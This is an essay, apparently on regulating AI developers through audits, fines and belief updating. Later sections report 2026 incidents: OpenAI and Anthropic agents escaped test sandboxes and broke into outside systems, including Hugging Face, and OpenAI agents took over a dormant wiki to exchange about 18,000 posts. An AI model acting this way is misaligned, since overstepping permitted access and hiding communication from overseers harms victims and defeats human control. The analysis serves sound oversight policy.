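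| False-alarm rate | Detection probability | Probability of a violation after a finding | Audit rate needed for deterrence | Compliant developers fined, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 53% | 52% | 75% | 8 |
| 1% | 80% | 14% | 51% | 51 |
| 5% | 94% | 4% | 45% | 226 |

Moving from the middle row to the first reduces wrongful fines by 85 per cent, but the regulator has to audit 50 per cent more developers. That seems worthwhile because there are only a few frontier developers.

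False alarms also limit how large a fine can be if developers are free to leave. Suppose access to a market, or membership of a voluntary scheme, is worth V = 30 to a developer before it pays the compliance burden of 20. A compliant developer stays only if its expected wrongful fines are below the remaining 10. The fine must therefore lie between two limits:

$$\frac{B}{a(d-\alpha)}\ \le\ F\ \le\ \frac{V-B}{a\,\alpha}$$

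If the regulator audits half of all developers, the workable range for the fine is 51 to 2,000 at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and 57 to 200 at 10 per cent. When the false-alarm rate is above about 27 per cent, any fine large enough to deter violators also drives compliant developers away. If membership is worth more when more developers belong, each departure lowers the highest workable fine for those that remain. This upper limit probably matters little for a market as large as the EU's, but it could be decisive for a treaty or a voluntary scheme.

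### Confirmation before punishment

The regulator can avoid most wrongful fines by fining a developer only after a second, independent finding. The chance of fining a given compliant developer then falls from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 16,000. But an audited violator is caught only 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8) instead of 80, because both audits must detect the violation. To keep deterring violations, the regulator would have to raise its initial audit rate from 51 to 62.5 per cent or the fine from 50 to about 62. Confirmation is cheap in this example, since the extra initial audits cost about 1.2 per developer and the second audits less than 0.1.

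The rule should include a second audit from the start. With a 14 per cent probability that the finding is a mistake, a second audit is just worth its cost, since the threshold is 12.5 per cent. If mistakes were half as common, it would not be worth the cost, and a regulator without a binding rule would skip it. The penalty for refusing to hand over logs should also apply to developers that try to block the second audit.

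In the meantime, the regulator can respond to the risk without treating the developer as guilty. If delaying a release would avert harm of 100, a 14 per cent chance of a violation justifies a delay that causes less than 14 in harm. A second finding justifies measures causing up to 93. These graduated responses suit weak evidence because the regulator can lift a delay if a finding turns out to be false, whereas a published fine damages a company's reputation even if a court later annuls it.

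### Changing the theory

If the regulator's theory of how developers behave made a finding very unlikely, the finding might be a reason to doubt the theory, and not only to judge the audited developer. In *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, Ortoleva (2010) gives the example of an investor whose economic model made a financial crisis seem almost impossible. After a crisis, the investor may look for a new model instead of updating the old one.

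Ortoleva makes this an exact rule. A person starts with several theories, each of which assigns probabilities to events, and a weight for each theory (a "prior over priors"). The person adopts the theory with the highest weight. If the adopted theory gave a piece of news a probability above a threshold ε, the person applies Bayes' rule within that theory. If the probability was ε or lower, the person uses the news to update the weights of all the theories, adopts the one that now has the highest weight, and applies Bayes' rule within it.

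Suppose the regulator gives a weight of 0.9 to the theory that deterrence works and 0.2 per cent of developers violate the rules by mistake. It gives the remaining 0.1 to the theory that violations are more profitable than it thought and 20 per cent of developers violate the rules. An audit finding has a probability of 1.2 per cent under the first theory and 16.8 per cent under the second. Because 1.2 per cent is below the regulator's threshold of 5 per cent, a finding leads it to reconsider the first theory. The updated weights are 0.38 and 0.62, so it switches to the second. An ordinary Bayesian would keep both theories and average over them using the updated weights.

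| Method | Probability that this developer violated | Probability for the next developer, before any audit |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule within the first theory | 14% | 0.2% |
| Ortoleva's rule, threshold of 5% | 95% | 20% |
| Bayes' rule across both theories | 64% | 12% |

Ortoleva's rule produces near-certainty because it discards the first theory, which still has a 38 per cent chance of being right. The result also depends on the threshold. At 1 per cent, the regulator would keep the first theory and its estimate of 14 per cent. If the second theory had started with a weight of 0.05 instead of 0.1, the regulator would have reconsidered and then returned to the first theory, whereas a Bayesian using both theories would have put the probability at 49 per cent.

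The rule was designed partly to describe real people, who tend to overreact to news they thought unlikely. It rests on an axiom called Dynamic Coherence, which forbids circular beliefs. Suppose a regulator would be sure of B if it learned A, sure of C if it learned B, and sure of A if it learned C. Its beliefs must then be the same in all three cases. Dynamic Coherence also restricts beliefs after zero-probability events, which the usual axiom behind Bayes' rule does not, so the published version, *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (2012), applies the rule to equilibrium refinement.

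The standard objection is that someone who abandons a theory in this way breaks Bayes' rule and so might accept a Dutch book, a series of bets that is certain to lose money. *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (Weinstein, 2010) shows that the possible losses are small if such changes are rare. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) shows that some non-Bayesian rules can do better than Bayes' rule when none of the theories under consideration is correct, which could easily be the regulator's situation.

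Averaging over both theories still seems better for judging an individual developer, since a company's guilt should not depend on an arbitrary threshold. But a Bayesian has to list the theories in advance. Under "reverse Bayesianism", a regulator whose finding reveals an unlisted possibility adds it to the list and leaves the relative probabilities of the old ones unchanged. If the regulator decided that 5 per cent of developers belonged to a new type, for example, compliant developers would still be 499 times as common as mistaken ones among the other 95 per cent. In an experiment, Becker, Sofianos and Trautmann found that people did not systematically depart from this principle when the new situation contained elements of the old one. The regulator could then use a threshold like Ortoleva's to decide when to review its list.

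### The escapes of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. No regulator's audit found these incidents, but they can be used to test how well the explanations above fit real cases.

OpenAI's models escaped to the internet while taking a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led its staff to the models' activity, they linked it to Hugging Face the next day, and the company publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July.

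*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic then reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, across three organisations. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic started the review on 23 July, notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the incidents.

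American state law probably did not require OpenAI to announce the breach. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which share a definition of a reportable incident. Three of its four categories require physical injury or enormous damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the breach met all of these conditions.

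European law is less clear. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters concludes that the breach probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules, because the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules do not apply during testing but says they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Both companies have in any case filed incident reports with the Commission, as Commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed in November.

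The two public disclosures are not equally good evidence of openness, even if both were legally voluntary. Hugging Face was already investigating when OpenAI made its announcement, so even a secretive company might have come forward, and the announcement's likelihood ratio is close to 1. Anthropic disclosed attacks that the known victims had not noticed, which a secretive company would have been less likely to do. But OpenAI's announcement had just made such incidents a public issue, so a company that expected questions would have had a reason to disclose before being asked.

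In a later case, outside researchers forced OpenAI to disclose an incident. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, they discovered that OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant website and exchanged roughly 18,000 posts there over two months. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, weeks after its leadership had learned of it. It later filed a report with the Commission, which would not say when it received the report.

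Anthropic attributes its own incidents to an honest mistake. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left a connection open. This is plausible, since an open internet connection does nothing to improve the result of a sealed test. But it is the company's own account, and Anthropic said it was arranging for METR to review all the transcripts.

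OpenAI's case is harder to explain as an honest mistake. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw models reach the internet in late May. After a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, staff decided the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI says those who responded to a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the agents' communication was.

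Both cases point to a type missing from the basic model: a developer that does not fully know its own training history. In the game of reports and audits, a false report is a lie. But if the regulator had asked Anthropic in June whether its agents had attacked anyone, the company could have sincerely answered no. A larger fine for lying would not have changed that answer, though a duty to search the records might have. Such a duty needs a minimum standard because, as Arnold and Llerena warn, companies that must report only what their risk assessments uncover have a reason to assess less.

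The search also has to be targeted. An auditor who read 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 transcripts at random would have had a 4 per cent chance of finding at least one of the six, and would have needed to read about 33,000 for an 80 per cent chance. Anthropic instead looked for signs of internet access and identified all three incidents within two days.

A developer's silence is weak evidence for the same reason. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all developers have had such an incident, half of them search their records, and a search finds an incident that occurred 80 per cent of the time. Even if every developer discloses what it finds, one that has disclosed nothing has a 37.5 per cent chance of having had an incident. A regulator that investigates only the developers that came forward will therefore miss many others that had incidents.

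### The Commission's response

The European Commission has so far escalated its responses gradually. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act, can begin with a request for information and carry out its own evaluation of a model if the answers are insufficient. A misleading answer can itself lead to a fine. The office sent its first requests to developers in late August.

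OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described by Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. On 9 October the European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss losses of control over AI models. On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies more specific questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies do not always know what their agents have been doing.

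On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, even though research is exempt. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still studying the companies' answers. The Commission had not announced any fines or formal proceedings.

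OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September with six initial reports, sets rules for the company's own disclosures and lets any employee flag a case for investigation. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports a publication target of six business days for simple cases and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases, which a regulator would most want to hear about quickly, have no deadline. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach would have been a complex case.

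How the Commission treats the two companies will affect what others choose to reveal. Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) quotes a warning that rules which discourage voluntary reporting could leave governments and industry less informed. Kaplow and Shavell's principle suggests how lenient to be: the penalty for coming forward should equal the expected penalty for staying silent. If the victims had missed an incident and it had a 10 per cent chance of coming to light, a developer that reported it would be fined 5 instead of 50. If the victim had already announced the breach and the chance was 80 per cent, the fine would be 40. By that standard, Anthropic has earned a larger discount for disclosure than OpenAI, though the penalty should also depend on how careless each company was beforehand.
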